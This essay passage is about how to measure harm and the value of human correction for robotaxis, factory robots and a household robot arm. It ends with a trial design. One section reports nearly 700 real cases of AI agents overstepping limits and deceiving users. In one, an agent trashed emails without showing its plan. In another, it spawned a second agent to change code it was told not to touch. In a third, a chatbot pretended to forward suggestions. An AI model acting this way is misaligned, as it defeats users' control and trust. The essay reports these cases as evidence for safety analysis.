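The injury rates in the second and third rows differ partly because Waymo counts every alleged injury. Waymo also raises the rate for human drivers to allow for unreported injuries and adjusts it for the streets its cars use most. The two analyses still find almost the same reduction, so neither set of choices is likely to have produced the result. The 95% interval for the reduction in the first row is 60% to 75%.

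The average covers cities with different results. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was slightly higher, though that figure is based on two crashes. Nearly half the Waymo cars in the institute's 64 crashes were empty, which may also partly explain why injuries were rarer.

The institute found no fatal crashes, but this is weak evidence about deaths. At the human rate, Waymo's 50 million miles would have produced 1.1 fatal crashes on average, so the chance of seeing none would have been exp(−1.1), or 33%. Zipper (2026) argues in *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* that nobody yet knows whether these cars are safer. The institute's data can't settle that question for deaths, though there is strong evidence in Waymo's favour on injuries.

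### Why neither record isolates human correction

Waymo's 68% figure measures the effect of replacing a human driver with the whole service, including its sensors, software, cautious speeds and remote advisers. It doesn't isolate the advisers' contribution. Measuring that would require comparing Waymo cars with and without advisers.

NHTSA's data make it hard to separate the remote operator's role in a crash from the automated system's, even within one company. Teoh and colleagues note that the category for a remote operator doesn't distinguish driving a car from advising it. Motorhead found that Tesla left that category blank for two of its five remote-driving crashes and reported its automated system as "verified engaged" in all five.

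One regulator's analysis seems to show the effect of takeovers directly. Wiacek (2026), in *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, sorted crashes by who was in control and whether the automated car hit the other vehicle or got hit:

| Automated car was the one that hit | Rear-end crashes | Sideswipes in the same direction |
|---|---|---|
| No safety driver | 6 of 262 (2%) | 8 of 242 (3%) |
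| Safety driver aboard, automation still on | 0 of 156 (0%) | 1 of 30 (3%) |
| Safety driver had deliberately taken over | 6 of 21 (29%) | 8 of 24 (33%) |

Safety drivers take over when the car is already heading for something, so the crashes in the last row were more likely to involve the car hitting it. The row therefore doesn't prove that people make things worse. Doctors face the same difficulty when they compare patients who received a strong drug with patients who didn't, since the strong drug goes to the sickest. The table also leaves out successful takeovers. If safety drivers had prevented 500 collisions and failed to prevent 14, it would include only the 14.

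A company could fill part of this gap by logging every takeover and simulating what would have happened if the person had not stepped in. The results would depend on how the simulated drivers and pedestrians behaved, but they would at least include the cases where the person prevented harm.

### Harm to the people who do the correcting

Companies put test drivers in cars that aren't ready to drive alone, so that someone can take over. In late summer 2026, TechCrunch reported on workplace injury records showing that the cars had injured some of these drivers. SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* reports a total of at least 24 injuries at Waymo and Zoox in 2024 and 2025, including whiplash and sprains.

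Most of the test drivers' injuries came from sudden braking. Transdev, the contractor that employs Waymo's test drivers, reported 11 injuries in 2025, according to BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*. In at least two cases, the car braked hard for no clear reason. At Zoox, some abrupt stops happened when the automated system detected an internal problem and shut down completely. Necessary stops can also injure people. One Waymo car braked so hard after detecting children ahead that its test driver missed 175 days of work.

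None of this appears in a crash rate unless the car also hits something. The institute's data contain one hint that sudden stops may also affect other people. Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, but other vehicles ran into the back of them only 40% less often, and that smaller difference could be due to chance. A driver who follows too closely is still usually to blame, but abrupt braking makes that mistake more dangerous.

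Waymo responded to the injury reports by pointing to tens of millions of miles driven with human operators, and Zoox said the injuries were few compared with its millions of miles of testing. They may be right, but calculating an injury rate requires the miles driven by the same drivers in the same years. Eleven injuries in 2025 would be 1.1 per million miles if Waymo's test drivers covered 10 million miles that year, but 0.28 if they covered 40 million. The true number of injuries may also be higher, because employers have to report only some of them, as Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* notes. Zoox drivers said the hard braking was still happening in July 2026.

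If a design relies on people to step in, any calculation of its harm should include injuries to those people. A fair account of a test programme would add the test drivers' injuries to those of passengers and people outside the car, then compare the total with the injuries that the drivers' corrections later prevented.

### Factory robots and humanoids

Injury records for factory robots go back further than those for driverless cars, but they are sparser. In 2023 Larry Layne, a researcher at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, searched national records of workplace deaths from 1992 to 2017 and found 41 that involved robots. Most of the robots were fixed in place, and most of the deaths happened when a robot moving under its own power struck someone. Many of those struck were doing maintenance, as Kenji Urada was.

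These records help engineers decide where to put barriers and when to cut the power. They contain little information about learning machines, since most of the robots repeated fixed programs. They also leave out the hours that robots ran, the near misses and the times when a worker stopped a robot before it hit anyone. US employers must quickly notify the workplace safety agency of deaths, amputations, hospital admissions and lost eyes, but they usually don't report a bruised hand. If a factory installed arms that yield when pushed and had fewer bruises as a result, the national figures wouldn't change.

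Workplace records also cover only workers. In 2026 a humanoid robot kicked a child while a person was operating it remotely. The records that Layne used would not include an accident like this. A maker that counted only errors by the robot's own policy would also leave it out, even though the kick does the child the same harm whether or not a person is controlling the robot. If remote operation is part of the product, its accidents are part of the harm with the design.

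### Nearly 700 disobedient agents

There is no equivalent of the crash reports for software agents. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, tried to fill the gap by collecting accounts from real use. TBS Graduates' *AI systems increasingly ignore human instructions* reports that the centre documented nearly 700 cases of agents acting against their users' instructions between October 2025 and March 2026, and that reported misbehaviour rose fivefold over that time.

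Some of the cases are failures to accept correction. One agent trashed and archived hundreds of emails without first showing its user the plan, much as happened to Summer Yue's inbox. Another was told not to change some computer code but started a second agent that changed it. Other cases are different, such as when xAI's chatbot Grok misled a user for months by pretending to forward suggestions to senior staff, which was dishonest but not a failure to stop.

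The collection proves that these failures happen outside laboratories, and it gives designers specific ones to test for. The second agent, for example, shows why a restriction should apply to the files themselves and not just to the agent that received the instruction.

The count of 700 cases can't show how common disobedience is, because nobody knows how many tasks they came from. The rate would be about one in 14,000 if they came from 10 million tasks, and one in 1.4 million if they came from a billion. The fivefold rise in cases from October to March doesn't show that the rate rose, either. If people gave agents five times as many tasks in March, the rate would be unchanged. If people also became twice as likely to post about a bad experience, the rate would have fallen by half.

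The total also doesn't measure harm, because an email moved to a recoverable folder counts as one case, and a deleted company database would too. Users can't report what they never notice, so the count probably misses many cases in which an agent hid what it had done. Agent companies could supply better figures by publishing how many tasks their agents were given, how often users tried to stop or redirect an agent, and what share of those attempts failed or came too late.

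### A trial that would settle it for one arm

The maker of the kitchen arm could get a clear answer by running a randomised trial before adding previews and learning from pushes to every arm it sells:

1. Give every household the same arm, with the same starting policy, speed limit and wired stop. Choose at random which half also get the new design.
2. Before the trial starts, define harm. It might include any injury that needs treatment and any damage above a fixed cost, whoever was controlling the arm at the time.
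3. Define near misses too, such as a full cup passing over electronics or the gripper coming within 5 cm of a face at speed. Record them with the same sensors in both groups.
4. Have people who don't know which group a household is in judge each incident. They should work from recordings that leave out the preview.
5. Keep every household in the group it was assigned to, even if it stops using the preview. Otherwise the design gets credit for the careful people who kept using it.
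6. Record the hours of use and the number of carries, so that an arm doesn't look safer just because its owner gave up on it.

Random assignment avoids the problem that spoils the robotaxi comparisons by making careful owners, small children and cluttered counters about equally common in both groups. A difference in harm larger than chance would produce must then come from the design.

The number of households depends on how rare the harm is. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the rate from r₁ to r₂, each group needs about

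hours = 7.85 × (r₁ + r₂) ÷ (r₁ − r₂)²

The 7.85 comes from the usual 5% limit on false positives together with the 80% chance of success. If the design halves the rate, the formula reduces to 47 ÷ r₁, so each group has to run long enough for about 47 harmful events at the old rate. With invented rates and two hours of use a day, a one-year trial would need:

| Harm to detect | Rate without the design | Hours per group | Households per group |
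|---|---|---|---|
| Any damage or injury | 1 in 1,000 hours | 47,000 | 65 |
| An injury that needs treatment | 1 in 10,000 hours | 471,000 | 645 |
| A serious injury | 1 in 1,000,000 hours | 47 million | 64,500 |

Detecting a 20% fall in accidents instead of a 50% fall would require about 7.5 times as many households. The formula also assumes that accidents are spread evenly across households, but a few chaotic kitchens will probably have most of them, so the maker should perhaps double these numbers.

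About 1,300 households in all, or 2,600 with the allowance for chaotic kitchens, would be enough to test whether the design halves injuries that need treatment. A trial of serious injuries isn't feasible for a new product, so near misses are worth recording. If they happen once every 20 hours, even 65 households per group would produce more than 2,000 a year in each group, enough to detect a fall of about 8%. But a preview might prevent many slow, obvious near misses and none of the fast kind that lead to injuries. The maker should therefore use near misses as an early signal and check whether the kinds that fell are the kinds that come before injuries.

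A robotaxi company could run the same trial by randomly assigning cars to remote staff who drive or remote staff who only advise. At Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, detecting a 50% reduction would take about 70 million miles per group, roughly a quarter of the distance its driverless cars had covered by June 2026. Remote help affects only a small part of that driving, so randomly assigning each request for help to one type of staff and following the car for the next few minutes would be more efficient. The company would then have to count all requests, including those that ended well.
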